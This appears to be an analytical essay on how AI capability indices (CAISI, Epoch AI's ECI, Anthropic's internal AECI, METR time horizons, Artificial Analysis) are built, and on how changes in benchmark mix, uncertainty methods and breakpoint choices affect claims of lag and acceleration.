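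PortBench is still a useful check on a developer's claims about coding. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8 and 60% for the older Opus 4.6. CAISI calls PortBench uncontaminated, but it hasn't yet published the full description it promised in May, and outsiders can't check the tests for faults.

### Why estimates range from two months to eight

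Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months on general benchmarks. This doesn't directly contradict CAISI, because Epoch AI compares open models with closed ones from any country, while CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones. An open American model would count towards the trailing group for Epoch AI and the leading group for CAISI. But the best open models have often been Chinese, so the definitions probably explain only part of the difference between the two organisations' findings.

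Epoch AI notes that its general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and it had to add 34 to build a separate index for that field. CAISI gives hacking a fifth of the total weight, and DeepSeek does poorly at it. CAISI's method would therefore probably show a longer lag for this model even with identical definitions.

Later estimates also differ. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models were three to six months behind. It also cites an Epoch AI estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap between GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5.

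| Estimate | Groups or models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own results, as interpreted by CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 2 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | About 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Chinese and American models | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 (from release dates) | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models and the frontier | 3 to 6 months |
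| Epoch AI, later in 2026 | GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures can't be joined into a trend. Even Epoch AI's own figure of four months in May and its later figure of six to seven months aren't comparable, because one is based on two groups of models and the other on a single pair.

How far Chinese models lag has become a policy question. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, arguing that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China. By that reasoning, a two-month lead leaves very little room and an eight-month lead leaves considerably more. Evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models behind over the past year, as Qian points out, but the size of the lag is much less well established.

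### How Anthropic joins its benchmarks to Epoch's

Anthropic (2026) described its own index in the April system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks. A day after publishing the card, Anthropic changed the wording to distinguish its internal version of the ECI from Epoch AI's public index.

According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic combines its own results with Epoch AI's public dataset, but the two have little overlap.

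Few models therefore link the two sets of results. If those models' scores are unusual, all the Claude models could move up or down relative to GPT-5 while staying in the same order.

This is one reason AECI scores can't be compared directly with public ECI scores, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on both. It matters less for Anthropic's main use of the index, tracking its own models.

### The slope ratio

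Anthropic looks for acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the AECI scores of its frontier models over time. The lines meet at a chosen model, called the breakpoint. The slope ratio is

slope ratio = points gained per year after the breakpoint / points gained per year before it

A ratio of 1 means progress continued at the same pace, and a ratio of 2 means the pace doubled. The ratio divides one slope by another, so it doesn't depend on the size of the index's unit, and stretching the whole AECI scale by 10% would leave it unchanged.

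Anthropic reported the following results for Mythos Preview.

| Breakpoint | Points per year before | Points per year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The slope before the breakpoint is almost the same in both rows, but the slope after it more than doubles when the breakpoint moves forward by one model. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two months before Mythos Preview, so a single new model determines the steeper line.

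Small changes in a score or release date can greatly change the slope of such a short line. Suppose Anthropic's models had been gaining 15 points a year and the latest one scored 150. Two months later, a new model scores 155. That is a rate of 30 points a year, so the ratio of the new rate to the old one is 2. If the new score could be wrong by 4 points either way, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6. If the company had released the same model two months later, the ratio would have been 1.

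The distance from the old trend line is a steadier measure, because a small change in the release date barely affects it. In its next system card, for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line that rose 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was therefore about five months ahead of the trend. That is a large jump for one model, but it doesn't show that later models will keep improving several times faster.

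### From a ratio to a safety decision

Anthropic consults the index for its safety policy and describes the test as a sustained doubling of the pace of progress because of AI. One of the two slope ratios is above 2 and the other is below, so the choice of breakpoint alone could change whether the numerical part of the test is met.

The ratio can't show the cause of an acceleration. *Claude Mythos Preview*, another page in the same online summary, reports that Anthropic attributed the jump to human research. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a review of cases in which employees believed the model had made a major research contribution by itself. According to the system card, as quoted in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, the contributions were real but smaller than first thought, or of a different kind. Anthropic admits it checked only positive claims, which could bias the review.

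In its later system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic relied most heavily on the experience of staff who had used the model and didn't consider it close to replacing senior researchers. It also used internal measures of research speed, but publishes little about them for competitive reasons. Outsiders can follow the arithmetic of the slope ratio but can't check the evidence used to determine its cause.

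### Why the error bars are wide

Most of Anthropic's older tests are now too easy for its best models. Opus 5 scores above the top human threshold on all but two of the company's automated research tasks, and Anthropic has dropped the hacking benchmark CyberGym because it is saturated.

A large number of benchmarks therefore doesn't guarantee a precise score. If an index uses 40 benchmarks for a new model, but only five are hard enough to distinguish it from slightly stronger models, the score depends mainly on those five. CAISI had an extreme version of this problem with the Chinese model Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only hacking. The overall estimate of that ability had a wider interval because it relied on ExploitBench alone, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

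Anthropic estimates the uncertainty in the AECI by refitting it 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and taking the middle 95% of the results as the 95% interval. In the example with five informative benchmarks out of 40, a random sample would include all five only about 30% of the time, so the results would vary noticeably.

This method probably makes the intervals too narrow. The random samples share most of their benchmarks, so they produce more similar scores than entirely new sets of benchmarks would. For a simple average of n benchmark results with variance σ², the usual sampling variance is σ²/n. Leaving out a random fifth produces a variance of

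(σ²/0.8n) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.25 × σ²/n

The spread is the square root of the variance, so it is half as large as it should be. An IRT fit is more complicated than an average, but the same problem should apply at least roughly. If so, the interval for Opus 5 would be about 154 to 172 instead of the published 158 to 167.

Even a corrected interval wouldn't account for the possibility that the whole pool of benchmarks favours the kinds of work that Anthropic trains its models to do. Refitting on different benchmarks from that pool only shows how much the result depends on individual tests.

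### What later models scored

Anthropic first published the AECI values only as points on a chart, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses values read off the image. More recent system cards give some exact scores. The figures below come from the system cards for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

| Model | AECI | 95% interval | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 157.3 to 165.4 | 67 |
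| Claude Opus 5 | 162.1 | 158.0 to 167.3 | 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 162.0 | 158.2 to 169.0 | 46 |

The differences between these scores are too small to rank the models. Anthropic also refits the entire index for each system card, so the Mythos 5.1 score isn't strictly comparable with the other two. The interval for Mythos 5.1 extends 7 points above the estimate but less than 4 below it. This asymmetry is expected when many tests are nearly saturated, because a score close to 100% rules out a much weaker model but not a much stronger one.

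The scores give little support to the highest estimate of acceleration. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 about three months after Mythos 5. In that time, the AECI should have risen by about 17 points at 67.4 points a year, about 7 at 28.8 points a year, and almost 4 at the old trend of roughly 15 points a year. It rose by 0.7 points. The intervals are too wide to exclude moderate growth, but a rise of 17 points should have been obvious.

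Anthropic cautiously describes Mythos 5.1 as above the historical trend line and roughly on the trend since Mythos Preview, with no signs of further acceleration. An early jump followed by slower growth would also leave the model above the historical line.

Anthropic's less expensive Opus models stayed close to the old trend until Opus 5 rose above it. Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above the trend, and Opus 4.8 was also on trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 concluded that the model didn't advance the company's capability frontier.

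None of these three models affects the slope ratio, because Anthropic calculates it from frontier models only. Anthropic left out Opus 5 even though that model has the highest AECI score so far. Excluding weaker models makes sense when the aim is to track the best ones, but if progress stalls after a jump, no new model enters the calculation and the old ratio stays high. Publishing how far each new model lies from the old trend, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.7, helps reveal a stall.

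### Did internal benchmarks exaggerate the jump?

Anthropic may optimise its models more for its own benchmarks than for public ones, even without training on the test items. Staff who look at internal results every week are likely to notice and fix the weaknesses those tests reveal. But this would exaggerate the jump only if Mythos Preview benefited more than earlier Claude models did.

The mix of skills an index tests could also affect the trend it shows. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models scored higher on software and lower on mathematics than their general ECI would suggest. The software advantage has been fairly consistent across generations, so extra weight on coding would mostly raise Claude's whole trend line without making it steeper. The mathematics gap may be narrowing, so an index with extra weight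 on mathematics could show somewhat faster progress for Claude.

The technology writer Ramez Naam used a Claude model to convert the Mythos Preview score from the internal scale to the public ECI scale, and the jump looked less impressive. His calculation is weak evidence, because his figure for Claude 3 Opus doesn't match that model's public score. Any such conversion would also be uncertain, because the two datasets overlap little.

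CAISI's tests provide better evidence that the jump was real. CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private, so Anthropic is unlikely to have tuned Mythos Preview on its items. The scores below come from CAISI's May evaluation for Opus 4.6 and its July report for the other two models.

| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 (February) | Mythos Preview (April) | Opus 4.8 (May) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | 60% | 80% | 61% |
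| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 46% | 66% | 48% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 79% | 90% | 87% |
| FrontierScience | 72% | 83% | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 91% | 93% | 91% |

Mythos Preview gained 20 points over Opus 4.6 on both PortBench and the hacking test, while the later Opus 4.8 barely improved on either. This matches the AECI, where Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's trend and Opus 4.8 was on it. The hacking comparison is less certain, because CAISI tested Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 with some safeguards switched off and doesn't say whether it did the same for Opus 4.6. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and also found a major advance in turning software flaws into working attacks.

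The jump was less unusual for the industry as a whole. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 scored 78% on PortBench, close to Mythos Preview's score, and 71% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, ahead of Mythos Preview. Some of Anthropic's acceleration may therefore have come from catching up with OpenAI in these skills.

Public ECI scores are consistent with this. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Epoch AI gave Opus 5 a score of 159 and Claude Fable 5 a score of 161. The scale is defined so that GPT-5 scores 150. The best of these scores rose by 11 points in the ten months from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 13 points a year. That is no faster than the frontier trend Ho and colleagues found in 2025.

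Only selected partners can use Mythos 5, so independent evaluators couldn't test it. Fable 5 is the closest public substitute. Anthropic describes them as two configurations of the same model, with stronger safeguards in Fable 5. Those safeguards can lower Fable 5's scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in Artificial Analysis's tests, the system passed about 8% of tasks to the weaker Opus 4.8. If Epoch AI's results included similar substitutions or refusals, the score of 161 would understate the underlying model's ability.

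Anthropic could test the objection to its internal benchmarks by calculating the AECI trend once from those benchmarks and once from external ones, using the same Claude models and breakpoints. A large jump in both versions would show that the acceleration doesn't depend on Anthropic's own tests. If only the internal version showed a large jump, inflation would be a plausible explanation, but so would a real improvement in work that public benchmarks don't cover.

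## How the benchmark mix changes the trend

Suppose AI models improve by 1 unit a year in mathematics and by 2 units a year in software engineering. An analyst's index covers only mathematics in the first year and gives both fields equal weight in the second. The index grows by 1.0 and then by 1.5, although progress has not sped up in either field. With equal weights from the start, it would have grown by 1.5 in both years.

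| Index | Growth in year 1 | Growth in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Software only | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Equal weights in both years | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mathematics, then both, with the score after year 1 recalculated | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Mathematics, then both, without recalculating | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The last row comes from comparing two different measures, the mathematics score after one year and the average over both fields after two years. If models start at 0 in both fields, these are 1 and 3. Only 1.5 of that apparent rise of 2.0 is improvement, and the other 0.5 comes from adding a field where models already scored higher.

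Epoch's version of item response theory would remove the false acceleration in this example, but it would also hide software's faster improvement. The fit can't distinguish software scores that rise twice as fast from scores on a benchmark with twice the slope, so it doubles the software benchmark's slope and the index rises by 1 unit in both years. CAISI's formula gives every task the same slope, so it can't make this adjustment. If the oldest model took only the mathematics test and the two later models took both, a least-squares fit of CAISI's formula to the log-odds would give growth of 0.75 in the first year and 1.5 in the second, so growth would appear to double.

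The ECI's benchmark mix changes over time, since the oldest models' scores depend on easy tests such as GSM8K and the newest models' scores depend on harder ones such as MirrorCode.

### Leaving out benchmarks at random

Ho and colleagues tested how much their growth rate depended on particular benchmarks. They dropped a random share of the benchmarks, refitted the model and repeated this 100 times. The table compares the result with two other fits from the same paper.

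| Data | Growth, units a year | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All benchmarks, 2023 onwards | 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| 100 random selections of benchmarks | 0.54 | 0.43 to 0.64 |
| All benchmarks, with earlier data added | 0.42 | 0.37 to 0.46 |

The random selections of benchmarks give estimates between 10 and 15 ECI points a year, so the upward trend doesn't depend on a few unusual benchmarks. Adding about 100 scores from before 2023 lowered the estimate more than almost any random selection did. Ho and colleagues left those scores out of their main analysis because they cover only a handful of models from 2019 to 2023, which makes it hard to link the older benchmarks to later ones.

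With the older scores included, GPT-4 is about 0.6 units above GPT-3, and GPT-5 is about 1.0 unit above GPT-4, although many people had found the second step less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the step feel smaller, but they also say that the estimates for the oldest models are especially unreliable.

Dropping benchmarks at random can't reveal a bias that the whole pool shares. Suppose a pool has six mathematics benchmarks, on which models improve by 1 unit a year, and four software benchmarks, on which they improve by 2. The average rate is 1.4. An analyst who repeatedly picks five of the ten at random will get a rate between 1.2 and 1.6 about 95% of the time, because nearly every selection contains both kinds. The range is this narrow even though the rate would be 1.0 with only the mathematics benchmarks and 2.0 with only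 the software ones.

Ho and colleagues think their pool of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and most random selections from it would lean the same way. No selection can include a skill that none of the benchmarks tests. If training on test-like tasks had inflated scores on every benchmark by 0.1 units a year, the trends from all 100 selections would include that 0.1.

### Do benchmarks agree with one another?

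If different benchmarks mostly rank models in the same order, the choice between them should matter less. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Across 17 benchmarks, the median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (The page's section on methods gives 15 benchmarks and swaps the last two figures, apparently by mistake.)

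The small drop from 0.79 to 0.68 is evidence that models good at one kind of test tend to be good at others. The ECI's median correlation with the benchmarks is 0.90, but that is partly circular because Epoch AI calculates the index from the same scores.

Including models released years apart raises these correlations. For example, two benchmarks might each test nine models, three from each of three generations. Both rank every newer generation above the older ones, but they rank the three models within each generation in opposite orders. The rank correlation over all nine models is still 0.80, above Epoch's median, even though the best current model on one benchmark is the worst of the current three on the other.

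METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, while Fiction.liveBench, a test of reading long stories, covers only models released since December 2024. Epoch AI says the wide range of release dates helps explain why METR's horizons and FrontierMath correlate highly with other benchmarks even though current models differ on them.

The number of shared models also matters. Epoch AI required only five for each pair of benchmarks. With five models and no ties, two unrelated benchmarks would have a correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time.

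High correlations support the claim that newer models are better across many fields, but even a perfect correlation can't show that all fields are improving at the same pace. In the example of mathematics and software, both skills improve every year, so successive models rank in the same order on both, yet one skill improves twice as fast as the other.

### General capability and "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) used principal component analysis to look for patterns in benchmark scores. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most remaining variation.

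The first component accounted for about half the variation. Its largest weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond. Since nearly every benchmark counted towards it, Epoch AI interprets it as general capability.

A model scores high on the second component by doing well on the benchmarks with positive weights and badly on those with negative weights.

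| Benchmark | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Carries out office tasks | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Uses desktop software | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Uses a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Builds factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solves research-level mathematics problems | −0.26 |
| Visual Physics Comprehension Test | Predicts motion from pictures | −0.28 |
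| VideoMME | Answers questions about videos | −0.35 |

The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the nickname "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues describe the pattern as strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, though the largest positive weights are on computer use and other agent tasks.

The evidence for this second component is modest. The component was only slightly larger than those Epoch AI found in random data of the same shape. Epoch AI also filled in many missing scores with estimates from the five most similar models. These estimates follow patterns already in the data, so they could make models look more alike, or a family resemblance look stronger, than a full set of tests would.

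A difference between developers can still distort a trend, because the leading model often comes from a different company each time. Suppose a Claude model leads with a general score of 150, and a year later an OpenAI model leads with 160. The Claude model scores 4 points above its general score on agent tasks and 4 points below it in mathematics, and the OpenAI model does the reverse. An index of agent tasks would rise 2 points, from 154 to 156, and an index of mathematics would rise 18, from 146 to 164. Most of the difference between those rises comes from the change of leader.

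The benchmark mix matters much more if developers are improving many separate abilities at once (what Epoch AI calls the "contingent" case) than if a single ability drives all the scores (the "deep" case). In the contingent case, an index built from tasks that developers work on could rise quickly while a neglected skill barely improves. In the deep case, a sensible new benchmark should show roughly the same progress as the old ones. Epoch AI regards the second component as weak evidence for the contingent case, since Anthropic's focus on agentic coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

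An uncontaminated benchmark of an unusual skill would be a better test, but outsiders don't know what developers train their models on, so they can't be sure which skills are unusual. Epoch AI also suspects that people pay most attention to new benchmarks on which the best models do badly. A collection of such benchmarks would exaggerate the differences between skills.

### Why domain scores can't compare growth rates

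Epoch's domain-specific ECIs can't show whether software has improved faster than mathematics, because they reuse the slopes from the general fit. If software scores have risen twice as fast as mathematics scores, the general fit will have given the software benchmarks slopes about twice as large. Converting the scores back into capability then gives about the same growth in both domains.

The general index fixes the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so the average pace between those two releases is always about 18 points a year, whichever benchmarks go into the index. A different mix can change only the scores of other models relative to these two.

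Domain scores can show when a model or model family moves away from its usual pattern. Epoch AI found that the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within 1 point of their general ECI, a smaller gap than for earlier Claude models. However, a domain score can be noisy because Epoch AI requires only two benchmarks in the domain.

Adding harder benchmarks can reveal differences between models that easier tests miss, as in Epoch AI's hacking index. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked similar at first because many of the tests used to compare them were close to saturated, and because some testers had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. After newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym became available, Epoch AI estimated that the April version of Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months) and that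 GPT-5.5 was three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

The same index provides much less evidence about how well models find flaws in software. Most of its benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a flaw, and Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. Companies with access to Mythos Preview reported many more serious flaws after its release, but they had also greatly increased their spending on the search. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A "cyber" index can therefore jump because of progress in one part of hacking, even when the evidence of progress in another part is unclear.

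### Human working time as a common unit

Comparing growth between fields requires a unit that doesn't come from AI scores. METR's time horizons use human working time. A model's 50% horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from existing benchmark results. The table gives the findings as of mid-2025.

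| Field | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and contest mathematics | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use (OSWorld and WebArena) | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla's self-driving software) | – | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | – |

METR found exponential or slightly faster growth in every field where it could estimate a trend. That supports using software and reasoning benchmarks to show rapid progress, but the rates vary widely. On OTIS Mock AIME, the time horizon doubled about every 3 months, or four times a year. For Tesla's driving software, it doubled about 0.6 times a year. Adding driving to an index of contest mathematics, with equal weight for each, would reduce the measured pace from about 4 doublings a year to 2.3, a drop of more than 40%.

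A field with the same growth rate but a lower level distorts the trend only when it enters or leaves the index. If computer-use horizons are 50 times shorter than software horizons, they are 5.6 doublings behind. Adding them to a software index at equal weight lowers the average by 2.8 doublings. With a doubling time of four months, that drop would look like losing almost a year of progress. If both fields had been in the index from the start, the slope would be the same as for software alone.

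Some of METR's growth rates depend on rough estimates of how long tasks take people. For LiveCodeBench, Thomas Kwa of METR used his own typical times on easy, medium and hard problems from when he was preparing for job interviews. For Mock AIME, he assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. METR says the trend is fairly sensitive to such assumptions.

The estimated trend also depends on how steeply success rates fall as tasks get longer. For benchmarks with only an overall score, METR assumed that success rates fall with task length as they do on its own software tasks. On LiveCodeBench, this assumption made progress look faster than a fit to the full data did. Success rates on that benchmark fall much more steeply with task length than on METR's tasks, so the assumption turned high scores into horizons that were too long.

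Human time isn't a good measure of difficulty on every benchmark. Questions about a long video aren't necessarily harder than questions about a short one, because they may depend on only a few moments. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR concluded that a plain percentage was more informative than a time horizon here.

The choice of fields may also make progress look faster than it is across the economy. METR suggests that people may build benchmarks for skills that are about to improve, and benchmark tasks usually take few resources to run and score, which makes them easy to train on. Management and nursing, two of the most common highly paid occupations in the United States, are barely represented. Driving shows the slowest progress in the comparison, but the data come from drivers' reports on Tesla's system, and METR thinks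 Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla. METR's current page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still describes the trends as similar across fields and the horizons as very different.

### When an index changes its benchmarks

Revising an index can cause a large break in its scores. When the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index moved to version 4.0 in January 2026, its highest score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*.

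Scores had climbed again by August, when Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 63. Two further revisions in September lowered that model's score to 51. The new leaders, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, scored 53. If the August and September scores were plotted as one trend, the best AI system would appear to have become 10 points worse.

The coding index had an even larger break. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a score of 80 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. By September, with the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0 in the index, Sol scored 55.

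Revisions also change the gaps between models, so subtracting a fixed number doesn't correct for them. Sol was one point behind Claude Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index in July and three points behind in September.

Astra's lead over its predecessor, Sol, also depended on the version. The lead was 4 points on version 4.2 (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and 6 points on version 4.3, which replaced benchmarks carrying 15% of the weight. The component scores from Artificial Analysis (2026) and the version 4.3 weights show roughly where those 6 points come from.

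| Component | Weight | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Points added to the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding made-up answers | 5% | 8% | 49% | 2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 40% | 59% | 1.9 |
| Accuracy on knowledge questions | 10% | – | 4 points higher | 0.4 |
| AutomationBench-AA (office workflows) | 5% | 60% | 69% | 0.4 |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | 10% | 27% | 31% | 0.4 |
| Six other components | 60% | – | – | About 1 |

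Two components with 15% of the weight account for about two-thirds of the gain. Without the score for avoiding made-up answers, Astra would lead Sol by about 4 points instead of 6. It is debatable whether that score belongs in a measure of capability, since a model can raise it by declining to answer more often, though Astra also answered more questions correctly. Astra did worse than Sol on GDPval-AA v2, a test of professional work.

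Using a different grader can also change scores. In August, Artificial Analysis replaced the language models that graded three of its tests and updated a fourth. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, more than a third of Astra's gain over Sol.

The September revisions also raised the share of the index that depends on private questions or answers from 20% to 45%. If public scores had become inflated, this increase would make later models look worse relative to the old series. Artificial Analysis retested several older models on version 4.3, so comparisons within that version are sound.

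Version 5 changed the balance of tasks again. The Artificial Analysis methodology for version 5.0.1 assigns 25% of the weight to two benchmarks that test work in a computer terminal. Version 4.3 had only one such benchmark, weighted at 10%. One of the two in version 5.0.1 counts as coding and the other as science, so the category weights don't show how much they have in common.

Epoch's pool has also grown, from 38 benchmarks in the 2025 paper to 41 in a later version of the documentation and 59 now. Each addition can change the estimated pace of past progress.

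### Has progress accelerated?

An average growth rate can be fairly robust even when a claim of acceleration isn't, because the claim depends on comparing two parts of the trend. Like Anthropic, Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to frontier models' scores, but they let the program choose where the lines met. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second slope was more than twice the first.

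The program placed the break in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units per year, a ratio of 1.95, just below the threshold. Adding the data from before 2023 gave a ratio of about 1.7. METR had found that time horizons doubled every seven months over the long run and perhaps every four months in 2024, a ratio of 1.75.

These three results make some acceleration in 2024 plausible, but they aren't independent. The two estimates from Ho and colleagues use mostly the same scores, and METR tested many of the same models on software and research tasks.

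Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data. When progress doubled in speed, the method usually detected this within two to three months, provided that all models accelerated and the noise was moderate. When progress was steady, it falsely reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period.

With that error rate, most alarms could be false. Suppose 10 of 100 periods contain a real doubling and the method detects all of them. It would also raise about 34 false alarms in the other 90 periods, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

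The simulation also leaves out changes in the benchmark mix. Each simulated model has a single ability and is tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks, whereas real models have uneven abilities and newer ones are tested on different benchmarks from older ones. In the opening example, switching from mathematics to both fields without recalculating doubled the measured growth, although progress had not accelerated in either field.

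Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, could have had a similar effect on the real data. Every model that raised the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. These models are especially good at mathematics and puzzles, which Ho and colleagues think are overrepresented in their pool, so part of the measured acceleration could be specific to those tasks. The estimated break came several months before the first reasoning models, which counts against this explanation, but the date of the break is uncertain.

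Ho and colleagues note that real progress could speed up gradually rather than at a single point, and that this would need a different method. Fitting two straight lines to a gradual curve still produces a break, but the break's date has no special meaning.

### Checks for a capability trend

Refitting an index while leaving out one benchmark at a time takes little computation. With least squares, even 59 fits would take only minutes. The analyst should publish the lowest and highest growth rates and name the benchmarks whose removal produced them, because a median can hide the effect of one influential benchmark.

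The next step is to leave out each domain in turn, which reveals dependence that random dropping misses. For an index that weights by benchmark, it also helps to remove near-duplicates such as ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 together, since removing only one leaves most of their shared influence in place.

These comparisons need a unit that stays the same in every fit, and the ECI's two fixed scores don't provide one. An analyst who claims an acceleration should therefore report a ratio for every fit, such as growth after August 2025 divided by growth before it. Ho and colleagues published how random selection affects the overall growth rate, but not how it affects the ratio of 1.95.

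Holding the mix constant still requires replacing benchmarks, because all of them eventually saturate. When shops stop selling a product, statisticians who measure consumer prices replace it with a similar one and keep the weight of its category. An analyst can likewise fix the weight of mathematics, software and other domains, replace saturated benchmarks within each, and run the old and new tests together on several models.

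If a domain has no tests from the early years, two separate series are better than one with a changing mix. In the opening example, a mathematics series would cover both years and show growth of 1.0 in each. A series for both fields would begin in the second year and show growth of 1.5. Neither would show a false acceleration. When CAISI dropped abstract reasoning between its reports on DeepSeek and GLM-5.2, it could have similarly calculated the lag for both models with and without that domain.

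Fitting separate trends to public and private benchmarks can reveal growing inflation in public scores. If models improve by 0.60 units a year on public tests and 0.50 on private ones, one explanation is that inflation is growing by 0.1 units a year. The comparison must use the same models and similar tasks. In version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, both coding benchmarks are public, while much of the private weight is on office work and factual knowledge. A difference between the index's public and private trends could therefore mean that coding had improved faster.

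A small difference between the public and private trends would also be hard to detect. The 95% range that Ho and colleagues report implies a standard error of about 0.056 units a year for their growth rate. Even if both trends were that precise and their errors were independent, the difference would have to be about 0.16 units a year, more than a quarter of the growth rate, to be statistically significant. Each trend would use fewer benchmarks and probably be less precise, so finding no significant difference wouldn't rule out substantial inflation.

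A claim of acceleration also needs to be checked with a simulation in which each model takes the same benchmarks it actually took. The analyst would give each domain its own steady growth rate, generate artificial scores and run the detection method on them. If steady progress often produced a ratio near 1.95, the changing benchmark mix and ordinary noise would be enough to explain the break in April 2024.
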